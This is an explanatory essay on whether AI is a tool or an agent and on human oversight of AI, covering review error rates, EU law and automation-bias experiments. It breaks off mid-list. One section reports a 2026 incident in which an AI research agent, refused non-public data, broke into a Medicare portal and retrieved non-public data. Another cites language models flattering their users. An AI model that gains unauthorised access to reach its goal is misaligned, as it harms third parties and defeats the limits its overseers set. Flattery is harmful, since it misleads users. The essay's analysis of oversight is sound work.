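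The philosopher Leonard Dung describes an AI system's agency as a profile across several dimensions, which avoids ranking very different machines on a single scale. The dimensions include goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, as Ranisch and Salloch (2026) explain in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*. For example, a chess program plans a great deal but can only move pieces, while a short script that deletes old files can do serious damage without planning anything.

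### Harari's claim and the objection from law

Harari's remark that AI is an agent and not a tool relies on a weak test of this kind. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that knives and bombs don't decide whom to kill, whereas AI can process information and make decisions, and that deciding doesn't require consciousness. One of the book's main examples is Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. Managers gave the company's algorithms the goal of keeping users engaged. The algorithms found by trial and error that outrage kept users engaged, and they spread hateful posts that no manager had picked. Harari assigns the algorithms a share of the blame.

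The example supports the claim that the algorithms were agents, but not that they weren't tools. They selected among options in pursuit of a goal, which puts them at least on Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's middle level. But Facebook was using them to make money, so they were still a means to an end that people had set. Something can be both an agent and a tool. A sheepdog, for example, passes all the weak tests for agency, and a farmer still uses it to move sheep. Margaryan's reply to Harari relied on a much stricter definition of agency, so each may be right under their own definition. They still disagree about blame, and the sheepdog example supports Margaryan's position on that, because the farmer is responsible for what the dog does.

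Osmond and Jego think the language of agency does harm once it gets into law. They compared the accounts of agentic AI in eleven frameworks, most from public bodies, with the technical documentation of six developers. Many of the frameworks describe systems that reason, decide or weigh trade-offs. The EU's data protection supervisor warned that such a system might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego object that such language produces "a regulatory object that does not exist", a being that deliberates and forms its own intentions. Regulators who believe in such a being will try to govern the machine's judgement and neglect what its developers allow it to do.

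Osmond and Jego describe an AI agent as a language model inside a loop. The model produces text. A surrounding program reads part of the text as a command, carries it out through an outside service and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. People write that program, choose which services it can reach and decide whether anyone has to confirm a step. A regulator can inspect all these choices. Osmond and Jego also reject sliding scales of autonomy because they think adding the loop produces a different kind of system.

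Their advice about what to inspect is good, and none of the weak tests contradicts it. Their case against the vocabulary is less convincing. Their proposed definition, a system that "pursues defined goals" by perceiving, planning and executing, uses much the same verbs they criticise. They also hold that an agent's intermediate steps are "inherently unforeseeable" by its developer. If so, a regulator can learn from a list of permissions what the agent could do, but not what it is likely to do. Someone who knows the goal can at least make a reasonable guess.

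Software teams already have to deal with choices that no person made. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a feature to a program and also sets how long the feature keeps users' data. The developer who approves the change may never have thought about the retention period. A team that regards the agent as an ordinary tool may assume that a person chose it.

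### Shneiderman and Maes

Interface designers argued over the same question long before language models. In 1997 Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at two conferences. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users see the objects they work on and change them with quick, reversible actions, such as dragging a file into a folder. In one of Shneiderman's systems, users look for a film by moving sliders for features such as length, and the matching films appear as dots on a chart. Users can see what the computer has done and why. Shneiderman argued that software that acts on guesses about what people want is less predictable and makes it unclear who is responsible when a guess is wrong.

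Maes replied that a screen could no longer show everything that mattered. Information was growing and changing too fast, and many of the new users had no training. They would have to delegate some of the work to software that had learned their habits and kept running while they were away.

Maes had earlier built an email agent that watched how a user sorted messages and estimated its confidence in each prediction. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent acted by itself when its confidence was above the higher threshold, and made a suggestion and waited for approval when its confidence was between the two. The same program could therefore work at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for one message and well above that level for the next.

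By the end of their debate, "direct manipulation vs. interface agents", Maes and Shneiderman were closer than its title suggests. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand and control their agents, and didn't think that agents needed a face or a personality. Shneiderman could accept adaptive software behind an interface that stayed predictable. But they had different tasks in mind. Shneiderman's sliders work because the user can judge the result at a glance. Maes was thinking of work that nobody would look at until it was finished, so the user would control it mostly by setting limits beforehand.

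### The dispute over "tool AI"

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool because it would be safer than an agent. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned of powerful AI pursuing the wrong goal, and objected that it had neglected this design. Karnofsky defined an agent as a system that calculates which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given its data *D*, and then carries out *A*. A tool makes the same calculation but only shows *A* to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it finds a fast route but doesn't drive the car.

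Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, replied that showing the answer was the hard part. A driver can check a route quickly, but a plan to cure a disease might have far too many consequences for anyone to read, so the program would have to select the ones worth mentioning. To select well, it would need to know what people care about, and giving a machine that knowledge was the same problem that had made agents dangerous. The display would also influence the reader, so to predict what would follow from recommending *A*, the program would have to predict how the reader would react. His argument has little force against a route planner, but it becomes serious as plans get harder for people to check.

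The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safer. First, waiting for a person is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its software act will tend to beat a competitor that doesn't. Second, a system that can choose its own actions can also choose which examples to study, which calculations to run and when to stop, so it should become better even at answering questions. If so, a company that wanted only good advice would still have a reason to build an agent.

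In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI would not have to be a single agent. It could instead be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, although no part of the collection would have long-term goals in the world. Drexler accepted that people could also build agents but denied that they needed to.

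### How the forecasts compare with the agents of 2026

Gwern was right that AI tools would become more like agents. Cheong and colleagues describe software agents that have gone from suggesting code to writing, merging and deploying it. Gwern's argument about learning has also held up well. Developers now train the leading models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when they work. This teaches the models how long to work on a problem and which intermediate steps to take.

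Drexler's picture fits part of what companies have built. Most agents start when a person gives them a task and stop when they finish it, and larger systems divide the work. Ranisch and Salloch retell a hypothetical case in which a patient with pelvic pain deals with a network of separate agents for general practice, radiology, surgery, scheduling and insurance. These are nominally services, but developers can make many of them from one general model by giving it different instructions and permissions. The radiology agent may stay within radiology only because nobody has given it access to anything else, whereas a circuit-design system of the kind Drexler imagined might be unable to do another job.

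Karnofsky's distinction still applies, but as a choice about how to set up a model. Osmond and Jego point out that a very advanced model which only produces text has no agency in their sense, while an older and smaller one can be highly agentic if a developer puts it in a loop and lets it change a database. So companies can still build tools. But the loop is a short program that anyone with access to the model can add, so a developer who releases a model as a tool can't guarantee that it will remain one.

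### The Medicare breach in two vocabularies

In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

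If the AI is described as a tool, OpenAI was running powerful software without the protections it puts on its products, and the software damaged someone else's security. OpenAI both made and used the software, so most of the blame is easy to assign. Describing the AI as a tool explains less well why it went to that portal. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says that its models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". People set the research task, but apparently no person made the decision to break in.

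Calling the software an agent helps explain the order of events. It had a goal, met an obstacle and looked for another way round. Someone who thought of it this way could have predicted that if one site refused it, it might try another. But the term can mislead people about blame. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Australian government's press release referred to "a rogue AI agent". The software had no loyalty to betray, but "rogue" makes it sound like an employee who betrayed an employer, which invites sympathy for the employer.

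Australian ministers have described AI both as a tool and as an agent, sometimes in consecutive sentences. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", as if it were a gun. He then says criminal law must keep up with how the technology "is able to act". The government has accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence of failure to prevent. It would apply to a company that develops a model "that engages in harmful conduct" and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop the harm. This wording attributes the conduct to the model, although the company would be criminally liable.

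Such an offence could close a gap in the law, because hacking laws generally require that a person intended to gain access, and it seems that nobody at OpenAI did. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

Describing the software as an agent would help a court apply the new offence, because what counts as reasonable steps depends on what a developer could foresee. A developer who thinks that software does only what people tell it to do will see no reason to guard against a break-in during a research task. One who expects it to keep looking for ways to reach its goal will restrict which sites it can access and monitor its runs as they happen. Calling the software an agent therefore needn't excuse OpenAI, and can make the company's responsibility clearer.

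### Whether the label changes what people do

Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Creativity*, distinguish how independently a system works from how far people perceive it as a participant. That perception may depend partly on wording, which experimenters can change while keeping everything else the same.

After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500, Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested whether calling AI a tool or an agent changes how people assign responsibility for art. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), they told people how an artwork was made, describing the AI either as a tool the artist used or as an agent that created the work. When the AI was described as an agent, people gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist behind the system. But the participants were judging a story, and few people at the time had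 used a system that could make a picture on request. People who use such systems every week may be less influenced by the wording.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether a label affects reviewers' decisions. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The proposed grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the work deserved a 2. The researchers decided at random whether to tell each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far these were from the deserved ones. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

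When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.59 if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject and county, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. Under either label, teachers corrected the harsh grade only about halfway, although they could have worked out the right one from the list in front of them.

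The experiment compared an AI with a colleague, so it can't show whether teachers would treat a "tool" differently from an "agent". It is also unclear why the AI label mattered. The researchers asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the grading, and they call their analysis of those answers suggestive. According to that analysis, teachers let the harsh grade stand largely because they thought the AI was competent. Yet on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and lenient versions, and the researchers don't fully reconcile the two findings.

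The label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological skills highly. Among the other teachers the effect was small and could have been chance. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, this experiment does not support choosing a school's or hospital's most technically confident staff to check an AI system.

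## How human review is supposed to catch a machine's errors

The Greek teachers had the facts and the power to correct a harsh grade, and that was not enough. For a reviewer to put a mistake right, five things have to go well, in this order:

1. The output reaches the reviewer before it takes effect.
2. The reviewer notices that something is wrong.
3. The reviewer works out a better answer.
4. The reviewer has the authority and the time to change the output.
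5. The reviewer makes the change.

Suppose the software fails to mark a faint tumour on a scan. To correct the error, the radiologist has to open the scan before the report goes out, notice the shadow, decide that it is a tumour and not an old scar, find a few minutes to compare earlier images, and record a finding that contradicts the software. Suppose also that the radiologist always opens the scan in time, and that each of the other four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the one before it has. The radiologist will then correct only 41 per cent of the software's errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41), even though each step seems to work fairly well on its own.

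The hospital's records won't show where the review failed, because an approved report looks the same whether the radiologist missed the shadow or saw it and had no time to follow it up. A sharper image may help a radiologist who missed the shadow, but it won't help one who had no time.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

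Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer using software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to ignore the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections with an office that routinely disregards them. An unattractive option still counts, so a worker who can stop the robot only by halting the whole production line has causal power, though they may hesitate to use it.

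Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about the situation to choose well. They need to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but in some jobs it must include social or cultural matters that the system's output leaves out.

A reviewer has self-control if they can decide on any course open to them and then carry it out. Someone who hasn't slept or has a very dull job may lack it. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective, however conscientious the person is.

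Reviewers also have to want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use real power and good information to lower the rankings of applicants they dislike. Conflicts of interest are more common than malice. A personnel manager might have to check hiring software for unfairness while answering for the quality of the people hired. If the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Even accountability can discourage reviewers from correcting errors, since a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

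Sterz and colleagues require the same three things, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, for moral responsibility, so they can define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A radiologist who could not have known about a tumour is therefore not morally responsible for missing it, even if they signed the report. The conditions that make review useless also excuse the reviewer, so it is unfair to use the reviewer as a moral crumple zone. People in this position seem to sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

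The definition doesn't specify how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and expect the threshold to vary with the job. Meeting the definition also doesn't guarantee that the final decisions will be better than the machine's own, because even a well-informed, alert and well-meaning reviewer will sometimes overturn a correct answer.

### When review makes the results worse

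Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether a scan needs a follow-up. Three quantities determine how often the final answer is wrong:

- *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong.
- *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *w* is the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

The errors that the reviewer leaves in place come to *a*(1 − *c*), and the new errors that the reviewer introduces come to (1 − *a*)*w*. So:

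final error rate = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 per cent of scans, and the reviewer corrects 40 per cent of its errors but overturns 5 per cent of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 scans, the AI gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of these and leaves 60. The AI gets the other 900 right, but the reviewer overturns 45 of them. The hospital ends up with 105 wrong answers, five more than without review.

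Review reduces errors only if the final error rate is below *a*:

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w* < *a*

Subtracting *a*(1 − *c*) from both sides leaves (1 − *a*)*w* < *ac*. Dividing by *aw* then gives the condition (for any *w* above zero):

*c*/*w* > (1 − *a*)/*a*

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. At an error rate of 10 per cent, those odds are 9, while the ratio for the reviewer in the example is only 0.40/0.05 = 8. The odds rise as the AI improves, so the same reviewer falls further short.

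| AI's error rate (*a*) | *c*/*w* must exceed | Final error rate if *c* = 0.40 and *w* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.078 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.061 |

In the last row, the reviewer triples the error rate. If they still corrected 40 per cent of errors, they would have to overturn fewer than about one in 120 correct answers to leave fewer errors than the machine made alone.

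Put more simply, with two possible answers, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. The reviewer in the example changed 85 answers, and only 40 of the changes were right, so review added errors. A hospital can therefore test its own review without measuring *a*, *c* or *w*, by following up the reports that radiologists changed and counting how many of the changes were right. To do this, it must eventually learn the correct answer, for example from a biopsy. The test doesn't work for judgement calls, which have more than one defensible answer, because the changes can't be counted as right or wrong.

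Catching more errors doesn't always help either. A radiologist might ignore the software and read every scan from scratch, with a 15 per cent error rate and mistakes unrelated to the software's. This radiologist would correct 85 of the AI's 100 errors, more than twice as many as the first reviewer, but would also get 135 of the other 900 scans wrong, for a total of 150 errors. Someone who redoes the work replaces the machine's error rate with their own. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on its results, but only by overriding it selectively, where they have information it lacks, such as that the patient had pneumonia last month.

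The formula counts every error equally, but few hospitals would. If the 40 corrected errors were all missed tumours and the 45 new ones were all unnecessary second scans, the review was well worth having. The formula also treats *c* and *w* as fixed, when both probably depend on the machine. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is most likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for the reviewer to attend to other things. So *c* may fall just as the threshold rises, though *w* may fall too. A reviewer who approves everything has *c* = *w* = 0, which leaves the error rate at exactly *a*, but the reviewer must still be paid and people may believe that someone is checking.

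### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which may include the right to have a human intervene.

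Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. It covers a loan refusal made by a bank's software alone, but generally not one made by an employee on the software's recommendation. A bank can therefore gain a legal advantage by adding a person to the process, whether or not that person corrects any errors.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped that change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported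 that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. For now the old article remains in force in the EU. Britain has replaced its version with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

The EU's AI Act goes further, because it covers what the reviewer must be able to do. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The people who do so must be able to:

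- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final version of this list with their own conditions. Overriding and stopping require causal power and self-control, and understanding and interpreting come under epistemic access. Little in the list corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do, not what they want. The list also mixes very concrete requirements, such as the stop button, with very vague ones, and it leaves out the system's input. A radiologist may fully understand the box on the screen without knowing that the software never received the patient's earlier scans.

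Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice or silence instead of checking the evidence oneself. Laws rarely name psychological effects, and Sterz and colleagues think the law's reference to automation bias looks out of place, because exhaustion, low motivation and several other biases can ruin a review too. The wording is also weak, because it requires the company to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of the tendency, and a radiologist can know about automation bias and still pass a scan because the software marked nothing on it.

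The Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or bodies. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 matches are false, and each checker independently rejects 40 per cent of the false matches and 5 per cent of the true ones. One checker would let 60 false matches through and reject 45 true ones. Two would let only 36 through but reject about 88 true ones, raising the total number of errors from 105 to 124. The rule still makes sense if detaining the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. However, it need not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if it is disproportionate there under the law.

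As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and remote identification. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, listed in Annex I. This group probably includes the hospital's detector, as medical-device software. The legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

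The Act requires the reviewer to have competence, training, authority and support, so companies know roughly what sort of person to appoint. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has also written a guideline on Article 14, so McClune (2026) goes too far in *AI's human in the loop means you* by complaining that nobody says who the person is or how a company should comply. But there is no settled test of whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a challenge even to define when oversight is effective or when a reviewer has recognised automation bias. An obvious test would be to compare the error rate with and without the reviewer, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this.

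### The case against relying on a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition. The policies cover decisions such as whether a judge releases a defendant before trial or which families a child welfare office investigates.

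Green explains that governments find this approach attractive because it seems to combine the consistency of an algorithm with the discretion of a human being. Officials have to treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances. These aims still conflict when a policy requires both, because each time a judge departs from the algorithm's recommendation for the sake of one defendant, some of the consistency is lost.

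Green argues that people can't do what the policies expect, since most of the research suggests that they can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions described. Green also argues that the policies do harm as a result, because they give the public a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or unfair algorithms, and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to junior staff.

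Sterz and colleagues read the research as more mixed and cite cases where operators caught a system's errors. But the objection about false security still holds even if they are right. An agency that has never measured how well its reviewers perform doesn't know which side of the threshold it is on, so it shouldn't present them to the public as a protection. Green notes that governments often defend algorithms as "evidence-based" but seldom offer evidence that the human check works.

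Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the planned human review is effective. It would publish the justification and could go ahead only after public review and approval. If the algorithm violated people's rights or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it at all, even with human review. This deals well with bad systems but less well with individual errors by good ones, since an approved benefits algorithm will still wrongly refuse some people and someone will have to identify those cases.

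*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) focuses more on how carelessly lawmakers add a human than on whether to have one. Crootof and colleagues call the mistake "the MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", like the one the American air traffic committee drew up in 1951. A legislator who sees that an algorithm lacks judgement adds a person to supply it, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. But a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer who leaves 95 per cent of its correct answers alone can do worse together than the machine on its own.

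They also argue that the law already influences whether organisations keep people in the loop or take them out, often with bad results. Article 22, for example, could reward a bank for adding an employee to its loan decisions. They advise lawmakers to choose among the many roles a human might play and then regulate the whole system of person and machine, using what engineers know about how people work with equipment. For the hospital, this might mean limiting how many scans a radiologist reviews in an hour, which would affect the result more than another rule requiring a radiologist to sign.

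### Dignity, appeal and accountability

Defenders of human review can reply that it was never meant only to correct errors. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, connects Article 22 with human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". A man who has lost his disability benefit may want someone to listen to him and consider his case, and he still has that reason for wanting review even if the official is slightly less accurate than the software. Green accepts part of this, citing the argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context, and evidence that people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

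This is a good reason to involve a human, but it doesn't justify a token review. An official who clicks "approve" without opening the file hasn't considered the man's case, so dignity also requires a reviewer with time, information and the power to change the outcome. Review may also increase the number of wrong refusals, in which case some claimants lose their benefit so that all of them can have a hearing. Many people would accept that for a benefit or a prison sentence, but it is hard to imagine a patient accepting it for a lung scan.

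Human review may work better if experts step in only when someone appeals against an algorithm's decision, as Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) propose in *How AI can Learn from the Law*. People who have been wronged are more likely to appeal, so the AI's error rate will probably be higher in appealed cases than in the rest. If it is 40 per cent, the formula's threshold for *c*/*w* drops from 9 to 1.5. The reviewer who made things worse on the full set of scans would then reduce the error rate among appeals from 40 to 27 per cent.

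People can appeal only against errors they know about and dislike. A patient whose tumour was missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and a student whose grade is too generous has no reason to complain. Appeals therefore work much better for refusals, where the person affected has both the facts and a motive, than for diagnosis.

Accountability is a third purpose, and it doesn't necessarily require anyone to review each case beforehand. A head of department with access to the records may explain and correct a decision afterward, and is often better able to do so than the employee who approved the output.

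### The people around the loop

Nearly all of this treats oversight as an interaction between one person and one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law arises from dealings with colleagues, clients and other professions. If expertise depends on these relationships, so does the ability to oversee an AI system, and the same radiologist might have a higher *c* in one hospital than in another.

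Banks worries that AI will weaken the relationships this ability depends on. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow might once have asked a colleague. If the software prints "probable nodule" with a confident-looking score, asking may seem unnecessary. Chatbots could make this worse by agreeing too readily. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. Banks infers that someone used to that much agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take. A chatbot that flatters its users is quite different from a nodule detector, but with either there is a realistic risk that people will stop consulting their colleagues.

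Developers should also be involved in human review. Radiologists notice which shadows the software keeps missing, and developers can change the threshold at which it draws a box around one, but neither group can do the other's job. Banks argues that developers should study how professionals work, not just consult a few individual experts, and that professionals can help choose and repair the data. Correcting outputs one at a time has repeatedly failed to remove bias from AI-supported decisions, which is a reason to involve the people who can change the system itself.

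Banks's emphasis on interaction can obscure the risk that two checkers who confer will talk each other into the same mistake. The AI Act's rule for remote identification therefore requires two people to confirm a match separately. A hospital might likewise want its radiologists to read a difficult scan alone before discussing it.

Banks also counts the relationship between professionals and the people affected by their decisions. The patient may be the only person who knows about the pneumonia that explains the shadow, and the radiologist will learn of it only if someone asks.

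## Automation bias and its opposite in experiments

Whether human review reduces errors depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many of its correct answers the reviewer overturns. Psychologists began measuring how people respond to machine advice in the 1990s, using students at simulated flight controls, and later researchers studied doctors using AI. Some participants showed over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. They made mistakes they could have avoided by glancing at another dial. Others ignored a machine that was more accurate than they were, an example of under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right.

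### Where automation bias comes from

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist clears a scan because the software drew no box on it. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, such as ordering a biopsy of a harmless scar.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces both errors to ordinary habits. People like to save mental effort, and accepting an answer already on the screen takes little. They also believe the machine is better at analysis than they are, so contradicting it feels like contradicting an expert. And they may relax because the machine seems to be monitoring the task too, as people do when they share work with a group.

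Attention plays a large part in this account. Someone with several jobs to do shifts attention from whatever the machine is handling to the rest, which is sensible as long as the machine is right. But a person who has stopped checking misses the errors that would have shown the need to check, so each week without a noticed error strengthens the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice and instructions do not prevent it.

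Suppose the software marks an old scar as a probable nodule, and the patient's earlier scans show that the spot hasn't changed in five years. A radiologist could make the commission error in several ways. They might never open the earlier scans. They might open them, see the spot is unchanged, and decide the software must have detected something they can't see. Or they might look at the earlier scans without noticing that the spot is unchanged, because they have already settled on the answer. The signed report would be the same in each case, but a rule requiring radiologists to open earlier scans would help only with the first.

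Alberdi et al. (2009) therefore objected to the word "over-reliance". It suggests that a person trusts too much, so it leads managers to prescribe training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes. The objection is fair, but the word is still useful in experiments to describe what people did, as long as nobody takes it for an explanation.

### A simulated cockpit

The classic experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on the same line of research describes the set-up. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in all.

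Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss things or give bad instructions, and told them that the map and gauges were always right. The students could check the aid against the map and gauges, which were on another part of the same screen.

The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of them (3 per cent), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41 per cent). On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, a commission error rate of 65 per cent, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

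The aid still improved the total score. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave 83.0 correct responses and students without it gave 71.9. Aided students gave about 6 fewer correct responses on the twelve events the aid got wrong, but they still scored higher overall, with 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7. The 1999 article reports that people without the aid did better, which is true of those twelve events but not of the whole session. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid got about one event in five wrong. They would probably have trusted a worse aid less, though, so the true figure may be different.

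The students followed the aid even though, on average, they underrated it. They estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. This suggests that overrating a machine is not the only reason people follow it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it had failed more often made fewer. These are only correlations, but they suggest that how people divide the job with a machine matters, as well as how accurate they think it is.

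A second experiment in the same report tested remedies on 144 students. Some worked with a co-pilot who also watched the screen. Some were told in training that they must verify the aid's instructions, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, regardless of condition. Reminders to verify instructions can't do much when the aid gives none, and the co-pilots, who also had multiplication problems to solve, may have relied on the aid as much as the pilots did.

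All these participants were students earning course credit, and their mistakes in the simulation harmed no one. The low stakes may have made them careless. But their check was also much easier than a radiologist's, because they only had to see whether a gauge was in the red.

### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance on an AI system is to ask people about it, but their answers predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define reliance as behaviour and treat trust as a separate attitude. Someone may distrust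 a bank adviser, for example, but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available.

Counting how often people end up agreeing with the machine isn't enough either. If a radiologist and the software both call a scan clear, the radiologist may have followed the software or may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer once without advice, see the AI's answer and then answer again. They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

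- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
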